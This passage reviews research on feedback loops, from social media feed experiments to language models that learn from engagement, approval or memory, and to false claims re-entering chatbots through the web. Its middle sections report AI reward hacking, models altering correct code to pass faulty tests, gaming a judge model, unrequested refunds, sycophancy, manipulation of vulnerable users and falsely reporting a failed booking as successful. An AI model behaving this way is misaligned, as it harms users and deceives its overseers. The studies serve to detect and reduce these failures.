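Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the algorithm leads people to follow new accounts, which stay in their feeds after they switch it off. If so, this is entrenchment, because part of the algorithm's effect would continue after people stop using it. It would also be a feedback loop that doesn't require retraining, because the algorithm's choice of posts changes whom a person follows, and those accounts shape what the person sees later.

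The researchers collected the first 100 posts in both feeds from participants who installed a browser extension, to see what the algorithm promoted. The algorithmic feed had a smaller share of posts from news organisations than the chronological feed (11.3% versus 26.7%) and a larger share from political activists (27.3% versus 21.5%). It also had a larger share of conservative posts (17.1% versus 14.6%). Liberal posts were more common in this sample, but their share was barely higher in the algorithmic feed (33.0% versus 32.0%).

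People who switched the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative activists, while those who switched it off kept following much the same kinds of account. The most direct evidence for the proposed cause comes from the chronological feeds that people who switched it on would have seen if they had switched it off again. The share of posts from conservative accounts was nine percentage points, or 60%, higher in those feeds than in the feeds of people who had never switched.

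This evidence comes from small groups. Only 556 of the people who began on the chronological feed let the researchers see whom they followed, and the 3.7-point difference in following any conservative account amounts to about ten people. The feed comparison uses data from the 599 people across both experiments who ran the extension at the end.

Gauthier and colleagues infer that the political effect persists by combining results from two different sets of people, because no participant switched the algorithm on for seven weeks and then off again. Users who had chosen the chronological feed were older, more often college-educated and more interested in hard news. The researchers found that the results held after reweighting the groups to match on such traits, but they acknowledge that an unmeasured trait, such as a desire for control, could explain both the choice of feed and the reaction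 to it. Opinions might also persist without the influence of followed accounts, simply because people seldom reconsider them within seven weeks.

The conservative direction of the effect may be specific to X at that time. Opinions changed mainly among Republicans and independents, and little among Democrats. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi calls the experiment methodologically sound but says the direction of the effect cannot be generalised to other countries or platforms. In his view, an algorithm designed to increase engagement amplifies whatever political content is already prominent, which could favour the left elsewhere. Gauthier and colleagues also consider the platform owner's preferences a possible influence, although they cite earlier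 research showing that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content before Elon Musk bought the company.

### Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election

In an earlier and better-known experiment, reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved a random group of Facebook and Instagram users from the default ranked feed to a chronological one during the 2020 American election. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, and less uncivil content on Facebook. Their political attitudes and polarization did not measurably change over three months, which seemed to show that ranking has no political effect.

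This corresponds to the right-hand column of the X table, where the result was much the same. All of these users had a ranked feed before the experiment, and the researchers did not switch ranking on for any group. Ranking may therefore never have affected these people's politics, or it may have done so years earlier through the pages and people they came to follow. The finding does count against the simpler idea that ranking continually sustains people's opinions, which would revert within weeks of its removal.

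Experiments in which people leave a platform altogether give some support to the second history, since leaving also cuts them off from the accounts they follow. Gauthier and colleagues cite one in which deactivating Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarization. In another, deactivation during the 2020 election reduced reported net votes for Trump, but the result missed the significance threshold set in advance.

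In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) raise a different objection to the Facebook experiment. After the election, Facebook made temporary emergency changes to its ranking to limit false claims of voter fraud. Bagchi and colleagues show that these changes reduced the misinformation seen by the comparison group, which still had the ranked feed. Readers could wrongly conclude that Facebook's ordinary algorithm protects people from misinformation better than a chronological feed does.

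Suppose, for illustration, that untrustworthy posts make up 5% of the ordinary ranked feed, 4% of the chronological feed and 3% of the ranked feed under emergency rules. Someone who compares the chronological feed with the emergency feed would find that removing the algorithm raises the share of untrustworthy posts from 3% to 4%. But in a normal month, removing it would lower the share from 5% to 4%.

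The criticism leaves the measurements of people's attitudes intact but affects how to interpret them, because for part of the study the participants who kept the algorithm had an unusually clean version of it. If the ordinary version influences attitudes, the experiment could have understated the effect. Only a company can say when it changes its ranking, which is also a difficulty for independent studies such as the one on X. Working with a company raises another concern. UCD, the university of one of the critics, reports that Meta funded the Facebook study and supplied 12 of its co-authors, but according to the study, Meta had no right to approve it before publication.

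### What people react to and what they want to see

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, asked 806 users of Twitter (now X) in February 2023 whether they wanted the posts that the algorithm chose for them, which neither of the previous experiments measured. Each participant rated the first ten tweets from their algorithmic feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. The tweets appeared in random order, and participants weren't told which feed each one came from.

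The researchers measured each difference in standard deviations of the ratings in the chronological feed. Tweets chosen by the algorithm expressed more anger (0.47), more hostility towards the other political side (0.24) and stronger partisanship (0.24). If ratings followed a bell curve, the average tweet chosen by the algorithm would be angrier than about 68% of tweets in the chronological feed. Reading the algorithm's choices also made people feel worse about the other side (−0.17) and slightly better about their own (0.08).

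Participants were asked whether they wanted to see tweets like these. They slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall (0.06), but preferred the chronological feed for political tweets (−0.18). Twitter's tests had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform, so at least for politics, engagement was a poor proxy for what users said they wanted. The experiment measured, on real feeds, the kind of gap that Kleinberg's model of impulsive and reflective users describes.

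Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from the ten tweets that each person most wanted to see, out of the roughly 20 they had rated. This feed was less angry and less partisan, almost entirely because it left out tweets from the other side and tweets hostile to the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. A platform that asked people what they wanted could therefore give them a calmer but more one-sided feed. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply without an increase in one-sidedness. But they had few tweets to choose from, and the algorithm had selected about half of them, so a feed drawn from the whole platform might differ.

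A newer study suggests that replies may contribute to the mismatch. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues surveyed 715 X users about their personal values and compared the answers with the posts in their two feeds (*Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*, 2026). Posts that conflicted with a person's values were more likely to reach the algorithmic feed than posts that matched them (Stanford, *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage*, 2026). Users were also more likely to engage with content they disagreed with. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions but seemed to have a disproportionate influence on the ranking (Slashdot, *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, 2026).

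This suggests a reinforcing loop for a single user. Someone replies to an infuriating post to object, the ranking counts the reply as interest, and the feed shows them more posts like it. The comparison of feeds is consistent with this loop but does not track it over time. Some mismatch is also likely in any feed that adds posts from strangers, since users chose the accounts in the "Following" feed themselves.

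As a remedy, Epstein and colleagues tried a browser extension that re-ranks posts by a user's stated values. Like Milli's third feed, it could end up echoing the user's own outlook, but it would still change the feed substantially. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), feeds that users configured according to their values had an order uncorrelated with that of the engagement-based feed.

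### Moving hostile posts up and down

Researchers can also change one kind of content and leave the rest of the algorithm in place. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) did this on X during the 2024 American presidential campaign, in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. Their browser extension intercepted a person's "For You" feed and sent it to a language model, which checked each political post for eight features, such as hostility towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. The program counted a post as hostile if it had at least four.

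The study had 1,256 participants and lasted ten days, with no changes to feeds for the first three. In one experiment, with 727 people, the extension moved hostile posts far down the treatment group's feeds. In the other, with 529 people, it added extra hostile posts. The control groups also had the extension, but their feeds kept the normal order. Participants rated their warmth towards supporters of the other party from 0 to 100 degrees before and after the experiment.

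| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Change in exposure, compared with control | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, after the study | +2.1 degrees | −2.5 degrees |
| Anger, measured in the feed (0–100) | −5.1 points | +5.1 points |
| Sadness, measured in the feed (0–100) | −3.7 points | +4.4 points |

These figures come from the 2024 preprint *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*. It equates the changes in warmth with about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties, which makes two degrees out of 100 sound larger. Both confidence intervals come close to zero (0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the first). But warmth moved in opposite directions in the two experiments, as expected if hostile posts were the cause, and about three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X. The survey taken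 after the study no longer showed the changes in anger and sadness.

This result differs from that of Gauthier's experiment, in which swapping the whole feed left affective polarization unchanged, but the two treatments were also very different. Switching feeds changes the amount of news, entertainment and activism all at once, and some of these changes could cancel out. Piccardi's extension removed nearly all of one kind of content, which the researchers chose because they expected it to polarize people. Their result shows that ranking can affect hostility, while Gauthier's suggests that X's actual ranking in 2023 did not affect it much over seven weeks.

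The preprint's evidence is mixed on whether a system that seeks engagement would promote these hostile posts. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. That would favour a loop that increases political content in general, including hostile posts.

The preprint found that showing people fewer hostile posts had no significant effect on engagement. In the published version, according to ScienceBlog, people who saw fewer hostile posts spent somewhat less time on X and liked fewer posts overall, although they engaged at slightly higher rates with the posts they saw. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* also describes the decline as slight. Even a slight decline could matter, because a company that chooses between ranking methods by time spent would reject the one that shows fewer hostile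 posts.

### What authors learn to post

The experiments that changed people's feeds on X, Facebook and Instagram reached only a small fraction of each platform's users, so they left authors' incentives unchanged. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that they therefore miss a second effect, in which authors learn which messages the ranking rewards with attention and gradually change the posts available to everyone. Such a feedback loop through the supply of content could do harm even if no single week of reading changed anyone's mind.

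An experiment on individual readers cannot detect this effect because both groups see posts from the same supply. Suppose that 10% of posts would be hostile if no platform had ever ranked by engagement. Authors have learned from years of ranking to write more of them, so the share is now 20%, and the algorithm selects among these posts to produce a feed that is 25% hostile. Researchers who move some users to a chronological feed will see hostility fall from 25% to 20% and estimate the algorithm's effect at five percentage points. Its full effect is 15 points, but the experiment misses the ten that come from the change in what authors write, because that change affects both feeds.

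Milli and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own study and in the Facebook experiment. They add that a chronological feed is not a neutral baseline even for a single user, because people often follow accounts they first saw through the algorithm. Gauthier's results directly support this claim about followed accounts, but there is less evidence for the point about authors.

Milli's measurements of anger and hostility are good evidence for the first step, that ranking favours certain kinds of post. The rewards may be large. In Gauthier's data, the median post had 933 likes in the algorithmic feed and 40 in the chronological feed. Part of that gap exists because the algorithm picks posts that are already popular, so the gap overstates what an author gains from being picked.

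Ceylan and Wood (2026) argue in *From likes to trusts* that users quickly learn from likes to share attention-grabbing content even when it is inaccurate. They propose rewarding people for sharing accurate information, and report that this can reduce misinformation while maintaining engagement. If people change what they share when the reward changes, the earlier reward was probably influencing them too.

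It is harder to show that likes change what gets posted across a whole platform than to show that they change individual habits. Many people post for reasons other than likes, and elections or wars change what people write about under any ranking system. A convincing test would have to change the rewards for entire communities whose members mostly read one another, leave other communities unchanged, and compare what their members write after several months.

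The same reasoning applies to remedies. If X pushed hostile posts down for everybody, the users who write them would get less attention and might write fewer, so the benefit could exceed the two degrees that Piccardi and colleagues measured. Those users might also learn to express hostility in words that the language model does not flag.

One result counts against the more alarming versions of the argument. Garrett (2026), in *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, combined records of Americans' online activity with two large surveys that questioned the same people repeatedly, one during the 2020 election and the other during the COVID-19 pandemic. Use of Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram was not associated with a significant decline in people's ability to tell true claims from false ones. The study is not an experiment, and it has a version of the same limitation,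 because false claims that start on a platform can also reach people who rarely use it. But if platforms were filling up with persuasive falsehoods, this ability would presumably decline first among their heaviest users.

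## Experiments on language models that respond to live feedback

A language model that writes social media posts can learn from likes what to write next, as people do. A company can train the model on users' reactions, which changes its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Or the company can leave the weights fixed and show the model how its earlier output performed, so that it can adjust the next version. Either way, the model may find ways to raise the measured reaction without doing what its users or developers wanted, which researchers call reward hacking.

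### Revising a post until it gets attention

Pan, Jones and colleagues (2024) studied models with fixed weights in *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*. Their main example is a model that tries to increase engagement on a social media account:

1. The model writes a post.
2. The post gets an engagement score.
3. The software adds the post and its result to the model's prompt, the text the model works from.
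4. The model writes a version meant to do better, and the cycle repeats.

Pan and colleagues call this output refinement, because the model keeps improving a piece of output. In policy refinement, feedback changes how the model approaches a task. For example, a user asks an assistant to pay a bill, but the bank's software returns an error because the balance is too low. The assistant then moves money from the user's savings without asking. A test in which every payment went through would not reveal this behaviour.

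As the model revised its posts, both engagement and toxicity (rude or hostile language) rose. Neither more careful prompt instructions nor larger models removed the effect. The models tested are now several generations old and the readers were simulated, so the experiment is better evidence of how the loop works than of how today's models behave.

Toxicity can rise even if the model learns nothing. Suppose 5% of drafts contain an insult, and insulting drafts always get the most engagement. The most engaging of ten drafts then has a 40% chance of containing an insult. If the winner competes against ten new drafts in each later round, the chance after five rounds is 92%. A safety test of single drafts would still show a 5% rate. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares this kind of selection with changing the weights and rewriting saved instructions, two other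 ways to exploit a faulty score.

*COBALT* (2026) describes a test in which models wrote programs and then saw the results of test cases, some of which were wrong. Even the latest models often changed correct programs to satisfy the faulty tests. Training on examples with deliberately wrong feedback helped only partly.

### Lessons saved for the next task

The effects of a revision usually end with the conversation, unless the system saves what it learned. Wahi describes a working system that automatically rewrote its own prompt so that another model, acting as judge, would accept more of its explanations. One revision raised the share accepted from 23.1% to 80.0%, mainly by adopting vocabulary that the judge tended to accept. The system's precision in identifying defects did not change. Staff can read and restore an earlier prompt much more easily than earlier weights, but they may not foresee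 how a small change in wording will affect behaviour.

Hernandez, Amado-Salvatierra and Hernandez Rizzardini (2026) describe a deployed loop of this kind in *An AI Factory for Technology Education*. Their system writes guides to software tools, measures engagement with its posts about them, and updates a strategy file it must follow in later runs. It published 26 guides in five months. One style of opening got 1.83 times the usual engagement in the first analysis and became the default. The system can also correct some of its mistakes, since it dropped an earlier preference for narrative openings when later data showed they performed worst.

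However, the file also lists rejected ideas that the system is not allowed to try again. With so few guides, a good idea could end up on that list by chance, and the system would then collect no evidence in its favour. This is the same problem as the video app that stops showing cooking videos to someone who likes them. A human operator can override any rule, but would need a reason to suspect that it was wrong. Hernandez and colleagues also note that engagement does not measure how much readers learn.

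Saved experience can change an agent's behaviour towards customers too. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), a customer-service agent whose memory linked refunds with high ratings began offering refunds that nobody had requested. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports a similar test of 11 leading models in sales, service, medicine and finance. Unsafe responses became much more common once the agents could use such memories, and changing the prompt had only a limited effect. Another language model classified responses as unsafe, so the exact rates depend partly on how it classified them.

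### Chatbots that remember their users

Many chatbots now store information about each user between conversations. This can cause a form of sycophancy in which the model defers to something the user said weeks ago, even when the question calls for a factual answer.

Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Recalling Too Well*. They generated conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken belief, then asked the model a related question with a known answer. In some tests the model received the whole conversation, and in others only the notes a commercial memory system had extracted from it. The table shows how often OpenAI's GPT-5.2 switched from a correct answer to one that fitted the user's mistake.

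| What the model received | Science and medicine | Moral dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| Whole conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

The extra question-only switches are random variation between runs. The increase seems to happen mainly because the memory systems save short pieces of what the user said and lose the chatbot's corrections. When the chatbot had criticised the user's belief instead of supporting it, Zep's rate on moral dilemmas fell from 24.8% to 15.7%, but Mem0's hardly changed. When the user also accepted the criticism, Mem0's rate fell from 42.1% to 6.9%. Saving the chatbot's side of the conversation, or a summary of the whole exchange, reduced the problem.

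Memory can also improve answers. In moral dilemmas where the user had been right and the model would otherwise have been wrong, the notes led the model to the correct answer 72% to 87% of the time. But in moral dilemmas a model might treat a stored belief as the standard the user wants it to apply, so some of the large effect on moral questions could come from personalisation rather than a failure to recognise the better answer.

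*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used real conversations from 38 American students, who asked a chatbot their everyday questions for two weeks and sent an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas based on Reddit posts where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the person had done anything wrong.

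Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave sycophantic answers 30% of the time when it had no information about the user. The rate was 45 percentage points higher with a memory profile distilled from a student's conversations. The increase was 33 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini, while GPT 5.1 did not change significantly. The full conversations had much smaller effects on the first three models, between 2 and 12 points. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction to personalise that came with the profiles may matter more than the information about the user. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes a useful check, in which a model sometimes gets a very different person's profile. If sycophancy rises just as much, the user's own views cannot be the cause.

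Neither Bensal's nor Jain's experiment completed a feedback loop, because the researchers did not follow what users said next. A loop would form if an agreeable answer made the user more confident in a mistaken belief, the user repeated that belief, and the chatbot stored it again. Glickman and Sharot's experiments make the first step plausible, since their participants gradually adopted an AI's bias.

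### A model that learns whom it can manipulate

When a company trains a model on users' approval, what the model learns is stored in its weights and can affect every user. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, published at the ICLR conference in 2025. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta with safety training, and had other language models play its users. In each round, the simulated users gave replies a thumbs up or down, and training made the approved kinds of reply more likely. The updated model then talked to users in the next round.

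At first, the researchers assumed that all users would reward harmful replies in certain situations. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence. When a flight-booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the failure, the model learned to report that the booking had succeeded.

They then made the therapy conversations more realistic by having most users reward good advice. Only a minority, whose background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, approved when it encouraged harmful behaviour. Even when this group made up 2% of users, the smallest share reported, the model learned to recognise its members and encourage their harmful behaviour while treating everyone else normally. The descriptions didn't have to state that someone was gullible, as long as they differed in some way between the two groups.

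Training favours this behaviour because it earns more approval. Suppose 98% of users approve only of good advice and the other 2% approve only of encouragement. A model that gives everyone good advice gets 98% approval, and one that encourages everyone gets 2%. A model that distinguishes between the two groups and gives each the reply it prefers gets 100%.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up 75% of the data, but it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations before each round of training often helped, but no version of this filter worked best everywhere. In the booking task, filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but the model learned to talk users out of the trip, for example by raising doubts about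 the weather. In the therapy conversations, the filter removed the clearly harmful examples, but the model learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

### Why average scores miss the harm

Standard tests also did not detect the harmful behaviour. After training with users of whom 2% were manipulable, the model's sycophancy and toxicity scores were no different from the original model's. The tests contained few of the cues that triggered the behaviour.

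Even a test on real conversations can make the harm look small if it reports only an average. Suppose 2% of users receive harmful replies in half of their conversations, and nobody else receives any. If all users have the same number of conversations, the overall rate is

0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01, or 1%

A chatbot that gave harmful replies in a random 1% of all conversations would have the same average. But over ten conversations, each of its users would have about a 10% chance of receiving at least one harmful reply, while a vulnerable user of the first chatbot would almost certainly receive one. If a million users each had one conversation a day, either chatbot would produce 10,000 harmful conversations daily. A reviewer who read 100 conversations chosen at random would have a 37% chance of seeing no harmful ones.

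Harmful replies may even raise the average approval rate. If they occur in 1% of conversations and raise approval there from 60% to 90%, the overall rate goes up by 0.3 percentage points. An operator would have to compare groups of users to find the cause, and may not know in advance which groups to compare.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined real conversations for signs that an assistant might undermine people's ability to form their own beliefs or make their own choices. Severe cases were a small percentage, but AI is used so widely that thousands of potentially harmful conversations occur each day. Users gave higher approval ratings to conversations with more potential for this harm. Training on those ratings without other safeguards could make such conversations more common, although the harmful content itself may not have caused the higher ratings.

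Newer models can also treat vulnerable people differently without being trained on their reactions. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) tested 15 models as shopping or service assistants with a hidden goal set by the business. Among the nine open-source models, signs of distress in a customer's messages raised exploitation by 6.7 percentage points, and signs of financial strain raised it by 10.4 points. But customers who knew little about the product faced slightly less exploitation than others. Models differed greatly in how often they followed the business's goal, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol did so in at most 2.1% of replies.

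### What real reactions teach a model

Meta has trained chatbots on the reactions of real users and compared the results in live tests. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company used the heart emoji that people can add to a reply. Only about 0.1% of replies get one, so the researchers first trained a reward model to predict the chance that a reply would get a heart. They then trained three versions of the chatbot with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights on predicted hearts.

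| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The chatbot learned to say goodbye more often, sometimes before the conversation was over. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Hearts are so rare that the 28% increase in them amounts to 28 more per 100,000 replies, compared with about 2,080 more replies containing "bye".

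The reward model predicted hearts well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the hearts that users gave. But it was poor at telling true replies from false ones, so a company could measure approval very well and still know little about the accuracy of the chatbot's replies.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate Meta project on the AI characters that people can chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The company developed 15 versions between January 2024 and April 2025, using conversations with earlier versions to help train later ones. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement in week-long tests.

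Version 12 was the exception. The reward model trained on user conversations rated it above the previous version 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50% to 65%. But a second reward model, trained on conversations inside the company, rated it higher only 43.7% of the time, and in the live test one measure of engagement fell by 2.9%. The chatbot had learned to score well on the first reward model rather than to satisfy its users. The company now treats a score above 65%, or a large gap between the two reward models, as a warning.

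Nie and colleagues also concluded that models should not be trained directly on predictions of users' reactions. Users tend to give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common, so a model trained on this signal can become sycophantic, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-4o update in 2025. Meta instead used the predictions only as extra scores when choosing training examples, and used the judgements of trained reviewers as the main reward.

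One small experiment revealed a loop that a better reward model would not fix. The researchers hid all emojis from the reward model so that they could not raise a reply's score, but the chatbot's average still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emojis per reply over 120 training steps because it was imitating earlier replies in the conversations it trained on. A chatbot trained on an older version's logs can therefore pick up that version's bad habits, just as AI-written web pages can influence later models.

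These live tests give stronger evidence of how people react than tests with simulated users, but only over the short term. The character tests lasted a week and had engagement as their goal, so they do not show whether users were better off.

### How well simulated users stand in for real ones

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) checked one of their simulations against real people. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each task, a model wrote two versions, and a simulated audience of 20 people chose between them. Training then favoured the version the majority preferred. The table shows the results for the training method that also taught the model to predict the audience's comments. A win rate of 50% would mean no improvement over the untrained model.

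| Model and task | Win rate | Misleading messages before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Misleading messages became more common in five of the six cases. The largest increase, 189%, was in Qwen's social media posts, but it amounts to only about three percentage points. Llama's posts became more popular and less misleading, so success with an audience does not always require deception. When real people compared sales pitches, they chose the trained Llama model's over the original model's in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, close to the simulated result. This supports using simulated customers to predict which pitch people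 prefer, but this comparison does not test the more worrying claims about elections or social media.

Williams's simulated users are harder to check. The researchers chose situations in which they expected problems, and they acknowledge that the feedback does not represent users in general. They argue that the feedback only has to be realistic for a small minority, since 2% of users was enough to produce the problems. They did not use real people because repeated rounds would have been expensive and the harmful advice raised ethical concerns.

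Real feedback would also be much sparser than in the simulation. Meta's reward model learned from about 100,000 replies with hearts. If 2% of users were manipulable and gave hearts as often as everyone else, about 2,000 of those hearts would come from them. That could be enough for a model to find a pattern, but the replies would cover every subject, and few might involve a dangerous request. But a large company can collect far more data than any of these experiments used.

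Sycophancy in a released chatbot does not prove that users' reactions caused it. Developers first train a model to predict text, then on example answers, and only later on people's preferences between answers. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) traced sycophancy through every saved stage of several fully open models and found that it arose mainly in the first two steps. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) examined 13 saved versions from five model families. Versions saved after the first step largely lacked the habit of abandoning a correct answer when a user objects, but every version with later training had it. Both findings are compatible with the example answers playing a large role, and developers choose those before any user has reacted to the model. Researchers can isolate the effect of users' reactions only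 by comparing versions that differ solely in how much they learned from them, as Han and colleagues did with hearts.

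## Audits of false claims that return to AI systems through the web

A chatbot that searches the web can be part of a feedback loop even if nobody trains it on users' reactions. Suppose an anonymous blog falsely claims that a town's tap water contains lead. A resident asks a chatbot about the water, the chatbot finds the blog and repeats the claim, and the resident posts the answer on a forum. The next time somebody asks, the chatbot can find the forum post as well as the blog. After more copying, a search might return these five pages:

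| Page | Where its author got the claim |
|---|---|
| Anonymous blog | Made it up |
| News aggregator | The blog |
| Forum post | A chatbot that had read the blog |
| AI-written guide to the town | The aggregator and the forum post |
| Estate agent's website | The guide |

Someone who counts pages will see five confirmations, although there is only one source. Suppose the claim has a 10% chance of being true before anyone searches, and an independent report is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. Five independent reports would raise the chance to 96%, but five copies of one report provide no more evidence than that report and raise it only to 25%. The aggregator's page would exist whatever the chatbot did, so it is not part of the feedback loop, but it makes the loop's output look better supported.

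### Evidence for each step

Publication is the best-documented step. The Pravda network, a Moscow-based group of about 150 websites, published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. The network copies its stories from Russian state media, influencers and officials onto sites that look independent of one another, so a single claim can appear on many pages without AI.

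Auditors can observe retrieval directly because many chatbots list their sources. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, asked chatbots in Mandarin how many Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach President Lai Ching-te. DeepSeek cited Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, for the false claim that more than a third of the population had signed. Microsoft's Copilot cited AmigoNews.net, one of 13 fake news sites that the Chinese government reportedly controls. A reader who tried both chatbots would see what appear to be two unrelated sources.

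It is harder to show that a chatbot's false answer reached a new page, because writers seldom say where their text came from. The AI Downside's *Model Collapse* (2026) reports a Pew finding that over a third of web pages published since ChatGPT's launch show signs of AI authorship. Many pages could therefore carry false claims back to AI systems, but this figure does not measure how many of them repeat a chatbot's mistake.

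Copies do reach trusted sites. *SWARM* (2026) cites an investigation by the Digital Forensic Research Lab that found references to the Pravda network on Wikipedia, on X and in chatbots' answers. People could have added the references on Wikipedia and X without using a chatbot, so they are not evidence of a feedback loop.

None of these audits traces a single claim from a chatbot's answer to a new web page and then to a later answer that relied on that page. This would be easier with a distinctive mistake, such as a wrong figure that appeared nowhere until the chatbot produced it.

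Corrections can also reach AI systems through the web and create a balancing loop, but they don't always work. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked several models about false claims before and after publishing articles on those claims, and multiple models gave misinformation both times.

### How often chatbots repeat false claims

NewsGuard regularly tests leading chatbots on false claims that are spreading online. The table combines figures from its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) and *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026).

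| Date of test | Chatbots | Repeated the false claim | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 10 | 18% | 31% |
| August 2025 | 10 | 35% | 0% |
| January 2026 | 11 | Over 28% | Not given |

NewsGuard attributes the rise between 2024 and 2025 to web search, which gave chatbots access to recent news but also to unreliable sites. But much of the rise came from chatbots answering questions they would previously have refused. Of the answers they gave, 26% were false in 2024 and 35% in 2025, an increase of about a third rather than a doubling. The share of all questions on which they neither refused nor repeated the claim also rose, from 51% to 65%. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) points out that web access and fewer refusals made chatbots more accurate on some prompts. Separating the two causes would require testing the same chatbot with its search tool on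 and off, because these totals combine their effects.

The January 2026 figure does not necessarily show an improvement, because the set of chatbots had changed and each test uses claims that are current at the time. Results for individual chatbots are also less precise than they look. The Decoder reports that in August 2025 Claude repeated 10% of the false claims and Gemini 16.67%. If each chatbot answered 30 questions, that is a difference of two answers.

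NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) compared chatbots with ordinary search. Journalists and NewsGuard researchers chose 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. They wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. In July 2026 they put the 30 questions to six chatbots with web access. The chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time.

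NPR also counted how often each tool failed to challenge a story at all. A search engine failed if every relevant result on its first page repeated the story uncritically. By this measure, chatbots did better than search engines, while the AI summaries at the top of search pages did worse. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, but Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of them. Poor sources seemed to worsen at least one chatbot's answers, since state-aligned sites appeared more often in Claude's failed answers than in its successful ones.

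Audit results also depend on what counts as a failure. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China claims 53% of the time, against 24% for ten Western ones. The gap arose mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to answer. A refusal leaves the user uninformed but doesn't create another copy of the claim.

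All of these tests use questions chosen to cover known falsehoods, so they cannot show how often ordinary answers are false. Google made this objection to NPR's questions, calling them "rare". NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells reliability labels for news sources. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) describes NewsGuard's September 2026 audit, which did find a problem that such labels might address. Of 168 answers about elections, 48.2% cited at least one partisan site made to look like local news, and only one answer identified such a site as partisan.

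### The dispute over sites written for chatbots

Some researchers believe the Pravda network exists mainly to influence AI systems, a tactic they call LLM grooming. The evidence is partly circumstantial. The network publishes an enormous amount of copied material, yet The Decoder reports that one of its sites gets fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than people, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). NewsGuard reported in March that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in a third of their answers. Price (2025) adds that 56 of the 450 answers linked directly to false stories on Pravda sites.

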